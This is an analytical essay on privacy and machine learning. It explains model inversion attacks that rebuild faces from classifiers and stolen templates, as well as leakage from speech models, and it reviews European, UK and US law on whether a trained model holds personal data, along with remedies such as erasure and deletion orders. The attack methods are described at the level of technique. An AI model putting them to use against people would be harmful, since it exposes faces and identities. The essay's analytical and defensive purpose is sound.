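In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried to recover faces from facial recognition models trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Online workers then saw the recovered faces and tried to pick out the same person from five photographs. For the simplest model, they identified the right person up to 87 per cent of the time when that person was among the five. The photographs they chose from had not been in the training data, so the attack had recovered a likeness of the person. More complex models gave blurrier faces.

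The attacker needed the person's name and, for the fastest version, the model itself. Someone who could only submit images and read the scores could also reconstruct a face from the simplest model in about a minute. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that doing this with the other two models would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 prevented a recognisable reconstruction, but they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

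The basic search fails on deeper networks. It finds patterns that the model confidently labels with the right name but that don't look like a face. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, solved this by restricting the search to realistic faces. They trained a generator G on public photographs of other people, along with a second network D that judges whether a picture looks real. Then they searched for the generator input z that minimises:

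−D(G(z)) − 100 · log C(G(z))

C is the probability that the attacked model assigns to the target person. The first term rewards realism and the second rewards a match.

The attack was tested, with full access to each model, on models trained with 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities. A separate classifier, which could recognise 96 per cent of real photographs of these people, judged the results. For the most advanced model, the classifier named the right person 46 per cent of the time and had them in its top five 76 per cent of the time. The older method scored 0 and 1 per cent. A classifier's judgement is closer to a biometric check than a human's is, but being the best match among 1,000 people is easier than passing a check that accepts only close matches.

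An attacker who already has part of a photograph can do better. When Zhang and colleagues blocked out the centre of each face, their attack reached 82 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a program that filled the gap without using the model. The difference shows roughly how much information came from the model.

Inversion is hard to explain as a model accidentally keeping training examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a face given a name is proportional to the probability of the name given the face, multiplied by how common such a face is. An attacker can get the first term from the classifier and estimate the second from public photographs. Zhang and colleagues proved that the more a model's predictions depend on a sensitive feature, the more closely an attacker can estimate that feature. A good face-recognition model therefore leaks partly because it recognises faces well, and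 removing duplicate photographs would not obviously help.

### Faces rebuilt from stored templates

Many current face-recognition systems convert each enrolled face into an embedding, store it as a template, and compare it with the embedding of whoever stands in front of the camera. Because these systems do not learn a fixed list of people, Marit could enrol at her gym even if her face was not in the model's training data.

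Someone who steals a person's face template can search for a face that produces a similar one. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes an attack called DiffMI that does this. The attacker generates a pool of artificial faces with a diffusion model, picks the three whose templates are closest to the stolen one, and adjusts them for up to 100 steps, stopping early if the match reaches 0.99 out of 1. The attack requires full access to the recognition model, but no training on the target's photographs.

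Other attacks only need to query the system. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes one, PIPE, against templates protected by cryptography designed for noisy measurements such as faces. The attacker uses public photographs to learn how protected data relates to faces, then generates a face from the target's data. The attack succeeds only if the system accepts that face as the person in the original image. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) concludes that the latest reconstructions "reliably pass face verification protocols".

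These attacks are the strongest evidence that a reconstructed face can pass a biometric check. But the thief uses the model to reconstruct Marit's face from a record in the gym's database. Deleting that record before anyone steals it, as Schneier recommended for customer files, would prevent the attack. Retraining the model without her photographs would not, because it was never trained on them.

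### Voices

Research on speech models mostly concerns weaker forms of leakage. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) finds that membership inference works on modern speech recognisers, and that HuBERT, a widely used speech model, retains signals specific to its training data. It also finds clusters for individual speakers in the internal representations of a version of HuBERT adapted for transcription, so a model can separate speakers even when its only task is to write down their words. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) applies membership inference to fine-tuned text-to-speech models without access to their parameters, but neither paper's results let an attacker hear the recordings.

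Some systems convert audio into units called speech tokens. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that these tokens can leak information about a speaker's identity even when the transcript looks harmless. Like a face template, the tokens come from a particular recording supplied to the system. A company that deletes its audio but keeps the tokens may therefore still hold information about its customers' voices.

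Voice cloning is poor evidence of memorisation. Zero-shot text-to-speech systems imitate a speaker from a short sample, so they can copy Marit's voice from her voicemail greeting even if she was never in the training data. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) proposes speaker unlearning for these systems to meet users' privacy requests. Such requests make sense even if the model memorised nothing, because the person wants the imitation to stop.

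By contrast, a model fine-tuned to speak like one person holds in its parameters what it needs to produce that voice, and anyone who obtains the model can use it to imitate the person. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board treats voice imitation as a clear case of a model that is not anonymous. The model still produces only a likeness, generating new sentences in the person's voice without reproducing any recording. Whether the imitation would fool a bank's voice check is a separate question.

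### Does it matter that a face cannot be changed?

People often argue that biometric leaks are worse than others because nobody can replace a face. Someone whose password leaks can choose a new one, but they may use the same face to unlock their phone, open a bank account and enter their gym. A leak from the gym could therefore cause trouble at the bank many years later.

This comparison only works if a face protects an account by being secret, as a password does. Marit's portrait is already public on the clinic's website. Downloading it is easier than inverting a model and gives a better picture to hold up to a camera. Many systems also check for a live person, for instance by measuring depth or asking the user to turn their head. A still image should fail such a check, although an attacker could try to turn it into a convincing video. PIPE counts as successful if the software matches a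 reconstructed image to the original person, which does not establish that the image would get past a live camera.

The fact that faces are publicly visible is less reassuring when an attacker does not know whose face to look for. A thief might steal face templates from an addiction clinic's entry system, with no names or photographs attached. Reconstructing the faces could let the thief recognise patients or search for them online. A liveness check would not prevent this, and the patients cannot change their faces.

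Nasr and colleagues note that LAION, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, contains mistakenly released medical images of several patients. A model that memorised one of these images could still reproduce it after the hospital had taken down the original.

Services can make a stored face template replaceable, though not the face itself, by scrambling it with a secret key. After a breach, they can issue new templates with a different key. This works only if the thief cannot reconstruct a face from the scrambled template. If an attack like PIPE succeeds, replacing the template still protects the account against use of the stolen one, but the thief keeps an image of the person's face.

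The permanence of faces therefore matters most when a leak gives someone a face they could not otherwise have found or connected to a person. Stolen templates can do this, but most of the photographs extracted from Stable Diffusion could not, because the web already held a hundred or more near-copies of them.

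## Is a trained model itself personal data?

Regulators disagree. The Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities take the view that a language model contains no personal data, even if its training data contained a lot. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model and on how hard it is to extract personal data from it. French, British and Californian rules are closer to the EDPB's view.

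The answer determines how much of data protection law applies to the model. Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing it. If Marit Oldroyd's phone number is in a model's parameters, every company that keeps a copy of the model is processing her data and needs a legal basis. If the model contains no personal data, the law still covers the collection of her details, the training and any output that includes her number, but not the parameters themselves.

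### The case that a model stores nothing about anyone

The fullest argument for the second view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) published in July 2024. It argues from how models split text into tokens. A typical model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and uses the same tokens in many other words. The model doesn't store the whole name, and its parameters capture only relationships between tokens. For instance, they capture that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for "effort"), which is a fact about German rather than about any woman called Müller.

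Information is personal data only if it relates to a person, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had found such a link in IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and codes that record someone's advertising preferences. The HmbBfDI argues that each of these stands for a particular person or something about them, whereas tokens and their relationships lack any "direct, targeted association" with individuals. On this view, an attacker's skill is irrelevant because the model holds nothing that relates to anyone.

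The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data the way the right key completely restores an encrypted file. A model generates each answer anew, while a database returns a stored entry.

Extraction experiments challenge this view, and the HmbBfDI has two replies. The first is that a model may produce a real person's details by coincidence. The second relies on *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling of the Court of Justice, under which a way of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. Extraction attacks may be excluded on both grounds. They require expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to tell real details from invented ones. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent on attacking ChatGPT covered the queries but not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for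 checking. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

Denmark's authority reached the same conclusion in guidance for public bodies in October 2023. According to the HmbBfDI's summary, the Danish authority considers a model merely the result of processing personal data, much like a statistical report that contains only aggregated figures and conclusions.

This view would still give Marit some protection. The developer would need a lawful basis for training on her signature, and a company whose chatbot gave out her number would have to deal with her complaint about the answer. The view would also spare companies some duties that are hard to carry out. A firm that runs a model on its own server cannot search the parameters for Marit and tell her what they hold. According to the HmbBfDI, nobody can adjust specific parameters without risking the whole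 model's performance either. There is some merit in applying the law to training and outputs, where people can see what happened to their data, instead of to billions of numbers that nobody can read.

### Objections to the Hamburg view

The argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A text file stores Marit's phone number as a series of character codes that every other text file also uses. The series relates to her even though no single code does. A model's token probabilities can relate to her in the same way. Some only reflect facts about German, such as that "ller" often follows "Mü". But if a model gives a high probability to six particular digits after Marit's name and "call me on", that probability relates to her.

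The Danish comparison works as long as the model really has mixed many people's data together. A table of average incomes by street is no longer anonymous if one of the streets has only one house. Models sometimes retain data about individuals too, such as the six usernames that GPT-2 reproduced from a single document. The point about encryption is true but leaves most of the question open, because a model can contain personal data without containing all of its training data.

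Whether the reply about effort holds depends on what the attacker wants. Researchers need the training data to prove that a phone number came from it, but someone who wants to harass Marit can just ring the number. The HmbBfDI's argument is stronger for bulk extraction, which leaves an attacker with thousands of strings, most of them invented, and no easy way to test them. The paper also says extraction has been observed in fine-tuned models, usually under targeted attack. However, GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned, and models can regurgitate training data without being attacked.

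A legal ban on attacks offers less protection for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model and prompts it on their own computer does not have to get past any company's safeguards, although they may be breaking the model's licence.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such models are not always anonymous, so authorities must assess them case by case. The Opinion guides those authorities but does not bind the courts.

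Some models count as containing personal data because their purpose is to supply personal data from their training. The EDPB's first example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. If a company made such a model from Marit's voicemail greetings, the model would contain her personal data whether or not anyone could recover a recording from it. The second example is any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. The Opinion does not discuss whether this includes general chatbots, which companies offer to answer all kinds of questions, including questions about people.

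For all other models, the EDPB applies a test with two parts. A model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

1. that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning each person whose data went into training, so a low average is not enough. In the Enron experiment, the models revealed about 2 per cent of all email addresses but 27 per cent of those that appeared at least 50 times. A developer who tested a random sample of people could easily miss Marit, whose signature appeared in years of archived posts.

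Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include the training data and method, how the developer releases the model, the cost and time of obtaining extra information that would identify someone, and the available technology and how it is developing. The EDPB also includes people who were never supposed to have access, so a developer has to consider whether the model's parameters could be stolen or leaked.

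The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) and the EDPB rely on the same paragraph of *Breyer* but disagree about how it applies. The HmbBfDI regards extracting personal data from a model as a laborious research exercise that may be illegal. The EDPB considers that attackers can, in some cases, extract the data with means they are reasonably likely to use, and that users can also come across it by accident. Accidental disclosure is harder to reconcile with the HmbBfDI's position because it requires no special effort and breaks no law.

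The HmbBfDI and the EDPB also differ on membership inference. The HmbBfDI sets it aside, along with model inversion, because such attacks show what data a developer probably used for training, not what the model stores. The EDPB includes both among the attacks developers should test their models against. Hamburg's distinction would matter little to former patients of an addiction clinic, because showing that their records were used for training could reveal that they were treated there.

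The developer has to prove that its model is not personal data. The EDPB expects records of where the training data came from, how the developer reduced the personal data in it, how training limited memorisation, and who tested the finished model and with what results. It also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters, which affects how much a model can memorise. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If an authority cannot confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance. Uncertainty about memorisation therefore counts against the developer, whereas under Hamburg's reading the developer would not need to show anything about the stored model.

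The EDPB's test gives no number for "insignificant". It also tells authorities to check that "any output produced when querying the model" does not relate to people in the training data. Taken literally, this means that a chatbot fails if it can give Barack Obama's date of birth without looking it up, as probably every general-purpose chatbot can. The case-by-case assessment would then matter mainly for narrower models, such as one that sorts customer emails by topic. The summary version of the test is less strict because it refers to likelihood, but even under that version it is hard to see how the likelihood of obtaining a famous person's date of birth could be insignificant.

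### One model in two settings

Suppose a model has memorised Marit's mobile number and, given a suitable prompt, produces it once in 1,000 attempts. A company first offers the model as a chatbot with an output filter that stops 99 out of every 100 phone numbers. Later it publishes the parameters. If each attempt is independent, and so is each mistake by the filter, the chances that an attacker sees the number at least once are:

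| Attempts | Through the filtered chatbot | With the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 99.3% |

The middle column may be too optimistic, because a filter's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the filter looks for strings of digits, an attacker who asks for the number in words may get past it every time. But the company can limit the number of queries or suspend a customer who sends thousands of prompts about one physiotherapist. Once the attacker has a copy of the model, the company can do neither, and the attacker can also see the probability of every token, which helps to separate real numbers from invented ones.

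The downloadable version almost certainly fails the test, because a 99 per cent chance after a few hours of computing is not insignificant in any ordinary sense. The EDPB also notes that an unknown number of people can use an unknown range of methods on a public model.

The chatbot is a harder case because its filter addresses only the second part of the test. It makes queries less likely to reveal Marit's number, but it doesn't prevent direct extraction. The EDPB says an assessment should also consider direct access to the model. The company's engineers have that access, and they can check what they extract against the training data. A strict reading would mean that no filter could make the model anonymous.

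The Opinion can also be read less strictly, because authorities consider context, including restricted access and legal safeguards. The EDPB accepts that authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one that only employees can use, and may demand different levels of testing. The same parameters could then be anonymous in a restricted internal system but personal data when published for download. This fits data protection law generally, in which identifiability depends on circumstances, but it means that nobody can determine a model's status by examining the model alone.

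Publication is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, advises developers who release an open model trained on personal data to consider the consequences of losing control over its use.

### France, the UK and California

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published practical guidance based on the Opinion in July 2025. It expects developers to analyse whether their models have memorised personal data, to test them with attacks where necessary and to document the results. If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it. The CNIL goes further than the EDPB in separating the model from the system built around it. A company that puts a non-anonymous model inside a system with strong enough safeguards, including filters, may be able to show that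 using the system does not involve processing the personal data in the model.

This would help a clinic that rents a well-protected chatbot to summarise its letters, but it would not change the model's status in the developer's hands. The CNIL has also joined other French public bodies in a project called PANAME to build a tool that tests models for leaks, which could make it easier to determine whether the risk of a leak is "insignificant".

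The UK's ICO has not published an equivalent of the EDPB's test, but in its December 2024 response to the generative AI consultation it rejected some developers' argument that models do not store personal data. It said that models can contain personal data and may embed their training data in a retrievable form, which has particular implications for open-access models. It added that more research was needed on when this happens.

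The ICO's position on filters also presupposes that a model can contain personal data. According to its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mostly argued that erasure requests should be met in the application, especially with output filters. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* reports that the ICO replied that filtering a model's outputs is not the same as deleting data from the model.

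The regulator, now called the Information Commission, returned to the subject on 8 October 2026, when it published expectations for developers of generative AI, with "models and personal data" as one of five topics. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten leading developers had by then changed their data protection practices, or committed to do so, after the regulator intervened. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds the expectations broadly aligned with the EDPB's positions, with differences in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of special category data. The UK does not appear to have moved towards Hamburg's view.

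California settled part of the question with Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect on 1 January 2025 and amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Its examples include compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This is close to the second part of the EDPB's test, but it depends on whether a system can output personal information, not how likely it is to do so. It also avoids Hamburg's question about tokens, because the system's output matters more than how it represents the information internally.

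California has the clearest rule that a model can contain personal information, but its definition of personal information is one of the narrower ones. It excludes much of the information that people or the media have lawfully made public. Marit posted her signature to a public mailing list, so if she lived in California, a developer could argue that her number was not personal information, inside the model or outside it. Under the GDPR, the number would still be personal data after she published it.

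### Identifiable to whom?

A ruling unrelated to AI complicates the European position. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with names replaced by codes that only the SRB could match to people. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

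The Court of Justice decided the appeal, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, and that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments could be personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The SRB still had to inform the people who commented, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

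The first point weakens Hamburg's argument because the HmbBfDI drew its idea of a targeted association from cases about identifiers and similar records. An opinion relates to its author even though it does not stand in for a person as an identifier does. If a model has memorised one of Marit's posts about the state of local hospitals, the post relates to her. This does not refute the other half of Hamburg's case, that the model does not store the post.

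The second point could help companies that use other people's models. A model might have memorised the remark about the village pharmacist who went bankrupt after her divorce, but not her name. A neighbour could identify her from the remark, but a software company in another country probably could not, so the remark might not be personal data for that company.

Marit's signature is different because it contains her name. Anyone who extracts it from the model can identify her, so holders of the model differ only in their ability to extract it. A developer has the parameters and the training data, while a customer may have only a filtered chat window. One could conclude that the same model is personal data for the developer but not for the customer, much as the CNIL's distinction suggests.

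Publishing the model makes that conclusion harder to defend. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that data which does not identify anyone to its holder can become personal data when the holder makes it available to others who can identify the person. The court relied on that reasoning again in *EDPS v SRB*. A company that publishes a model therefore has to consider whether the public can identify people from it.

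In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of the ruling into the GDPR as part of a package of digital law changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person with means it was reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This second provision would have weakened the rule from the vehicle case. For models, it would have mattered most for the pharmacist and least for Marit, because her name comes with her number.

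The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS jointly urged both not to adopt it, arguing that it went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

Another part of the proposal suggests that the Commission disagrees with Hamburg. It covers special category data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in a training set or a model despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The Commission would have had no reason to include models in this rule if it thought they could not contain personal data.

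The EDPB has accepted something similar for data collection. Under its 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, as Jameson describes them, sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally may in some cases escape the strict prohibition. The collection must be unintentional and comparable to a search engine's activity. The developer must also have had real difficulty knowing beforehand whether it would capture such data, and must take measures to prevent the data from spreading.

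### Do the parameters contain copies?

Copyright courts have faced a similar question, and two of them gave apparently opposite answers within a week in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued before the High Court in London that Stability AI had brought Stable Diffusion into the UK and that the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible object such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy. She found that training on photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's parameters, but that the parameters had never stored those photographs. Smith later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

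In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely accurately in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised them, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts but reflect what they have learned from the whole collection. The court held that the parameters contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though these took the form of probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal.

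The London court's reasoning supports the HmbBfDI's, but the Munich court's contradicts it much more directly. The HmbBfDI had argued that a model produces something new each time and stores only abstract relationships. The Munich court based its reasoning on the fact that people could perceive the lyrics again with technical help.

Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA showed that specific lyrics came out of the model. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing copies of its photographs, and did not claim that the parameters held any. The London ruling therefore gives little guidance on pictures that Stable Diffusion has memorised, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that version 1.4 reproduced. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model.

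Copyright law doesn't determine whether a model contains personal data, because copyright and data protection cover different things. Copyright protects original expression, not facts, so nobody could sue for infringement over a person's mobile number. Data protection law covers that number and also false statements about the person. A model could therefore contain plenty of personal data without containing any copy that a copyright court would recognise.

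The Munich court's way of proving memorisation does carry over to personal data. The court inferred that the model had stored the lyrics because its output matched them in too much detail to be chance. That reasoning works well for nine sets of lyrics and would work nearly as well for Marit's phone number, but not for her email address, which a model could guess.

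## What can people and regulators demand once data is in a model?

Under European law, people can ask a developer to give them a copy of their personal data, correct it or erase it, and regulators can order the developer to delete a whole model. Developers can usually act on a person's request in the training data and in a chatbot's answers, but they can do much less about the model's parameters.

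### Marit's request

Suppose Marit Oldroyd finds that a chatbot's answers include her mobile number and a false claim that she has lost her licence to practise. Under the GDPR, she can ask the developer to give her access to her data, correct any errors in it and, on certain grounds, erase it. Those grounds include unlawful processing and a successful objection to processing based on "legitimate interests", the legal basis LLM developers commonly rely on. The developer normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. It can refuse to erase data it needs to keep for reasons such as freedom of expression.

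The training set is the easiest place to start, because the developer can search it for her name, email address and number. The GDPR does not oblige a company to gather extra information just to work out which Marit Oldroyd is asking, but she can supply it herself. The search should find her signature, including the copies in other people's quoted replies, but it would probably miss a post about "the physio by the station". Deleting these passages keeps them out of future models but does not change the current one. The developer's crawler may collect the same archive again next year, so the developer has to keep a record of Marit's details to go on excluding them. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list of this kind for web scraping, which people could join before any data is collected.

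The developer can test for Marit's number better than any outsider, although nobody can look her up in the parameters. It can prompt the model with the text before the number in her posts and see how probable the digits are. If the model gives each of the 11 digits a probability of 80 per cent, the whole number will come out about once in 12 attempts (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086). A low probability would not prove that the number isn't memorised, but Marit would learn more from it than from a standard reply that the model is not a database.

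The EDPB similarly suggests that developers let people report memorised data and the circumstances in which it appears, then reproduce the problem and assess which unlearning techniques might fix it. However, it lists this among the safeguards that go beyond what the law already requires and can help a developer justify its training.

To erase the number from the parameters, the developer would have to retrain the model without Marit's posts or use unlearning, which may not remove it fully. Correcting the claim about her licence is harder because the claim may not appear in any training document, leaving no passage to fix.

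The developer has most control over the outputs. It can block Marit's number, make the chatbot check the professional register before answering, or refuse all questions about her. These measures protect her only in the developer's own service, and the ICO does not accept filtering as deletion.

| Where the data is | Access | Correction | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Search for her name and contact details | Edit or annotate the text | Delete the passages, which helps only later models |
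| Parameters | Test how probable her details are | Train further, with uncertain side effects | Retrain without her data, or try unlearning |
| Outputs | Provide stored answers and run test prompts | Supply the right facts through search | Block her details, or her name |

### What developers offer

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. One condition for lifting the order was that people, including non-users, could have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI offered erasure and told the Garante that it could not yet make corrections. ChatGPT returned about a month after the order. OpenAI has since warned in its privacy policy that it may not be able to correct every inaccuracy, and has offered a form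 for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers.

Such removal can take out more than the disputed data. In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too. noyb also complained that OpenAI had answered an access request without disclosing what data it held about the person or the data's source.

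Later that year, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off mid-answer when it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier claimed that he went to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. Another was David Mayer, a name shared by many people, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking Marit's name in this way would stop the false claim about her licence, but it would also stop patients from finding her through the chatbot.

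Objecting before training works better than acting afterwards, but people have to hear about the training in time. Meta began training on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025. Users who had objected by then could keep their posts out of the training data, while later objections affected only future training. An objection at either stage didn't cover what other people had posted about the user.

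### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy principle, and that a general warning about possible mistakes did not excuse this. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it would stop producing such results. The complaint is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the supervision of OpenAI in the EU because the company's European base is there.

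The case is weak evidence of memorisation. The model may have memorised the details about Holmen's family or guessed them, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell which. It cannot have memorised a report of the murders, since they never happened, although it may have drawn parts of the story from reports of other crimes. Deleting every page about Holmen from the training data might therefore not have prevented the answer.

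But the complaint does not depend on memorisation, since even Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that a company must deal with complaints about outputs. What the model stores matters mainly for the remedy. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. If the DPC treats the case as being about outputs, it could accept web search as an adequate fix. To order a change to the model, the DPC would have to decide whether the parameters hold anything about Holmen.

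The case also shows a limit to the argument for holding less data. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it access to more information. A model that holds little information about a private individual may be more likely to generate false claims about them, unless it has also been trained to respond that it lacks the information.

### Models built on unlawfully processed data

An individual's request concerns one person's data, but a regulator may find that a developer had no legal basis for using any of the personal data in a training set. According to EDPB Opinion 28/2024, the regulator can then fine the developer, temporarily restrict processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. It can order erasure even if nobody has requested it.

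Any order must be proportionate. Authorities can consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider whether the developer could fix the fault another way, such as by retraining the model.

The Opinion then uses three scenarios to consider how the original breach affects later use of the model. Suppose a developer trained a model on Marit's mailing list without a valid legal basis.

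In the first scenario, the model still contains personal data and the same developer runs it as a chatbot. If an authority orders the developer to delete Marit's data, the developer can no longer use that data in the chatbot. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh those interests against Marit's. The unlawful training counts against the developer, as does the possibility that she did not expect her posts to be used this way.

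In the second scenario, a different company, such as a firm that sells software to clinics, runs the same model. That firm did not scrape the mailing list, but it has to show that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB expects it to check where the training data came from, whether any came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The checks should be more thorough when the firm's use creates more risk for people in the training data. A filter that the developer built in and the firm cannot remove can count in the firm's favour. A declaration under the EU's AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law may also help, but it is not conclusive.

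In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If the developer can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect that later use. The clinics' software firm would still need a legal basis to process the patient letters its customers feed into the model.

The reasoning is that the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, so if running the model processes none of Marit's data, the original fault has no later processing of her data to affect.

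One objection is that a developer could take personal data unlawfully, train a valuable model on it, remove the traces and keep the profits. The EDPB's partial answer is that authorities can still impose corrective measures for the original training, including fines and, in principle, deletion of the model. But deletion would be hard to justify as proportionate once the model posed no risk to the people in the training data. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection law.

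These scenarios support one part of the liability argument, that memorised data can extend a developer's legal problem from training to every later use of the model, including use by its customers. A developer can avoid this by proving that it prevented memorisation, but it is unlikely to manage this for a general chatbot.

### Deletion orders and fines

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models without asking whether the models had memorised anything. It relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

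Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' photographs to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over face recognition and had broken its promise to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts. A settlement announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

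In December 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

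Both companies would have faced these orders even if nobody could have recovered faces from their models. In Everalbum's case, the FTC was taking away the benefit of data the company should not have used, so removing duplicates or limiting memorisation would not have let it keep the model. Memorised data is therefore not a developer's only legal exposure. Proof that a model is anonymous could protect it in Europe, but would not necessarily do so under the American approach.

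Both cases concerned face recognition for a particular purpose. Deleting a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would affect far more users and businesses, and a European authority would have to take feasibility into account. For an open-weight model, an order against the developer would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. The people running those copies would be responsible for their own use, as in the EDPB's second scenario, but a regulator would have to find them to enforce this.

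In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Garante also found failures in transparency, age checks and the reporting of a March 2023 data breach. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data and how people can object, but did not order it to delete the model. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the case is no longer a precedent for punishing unlawful training.

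### The UK commitments

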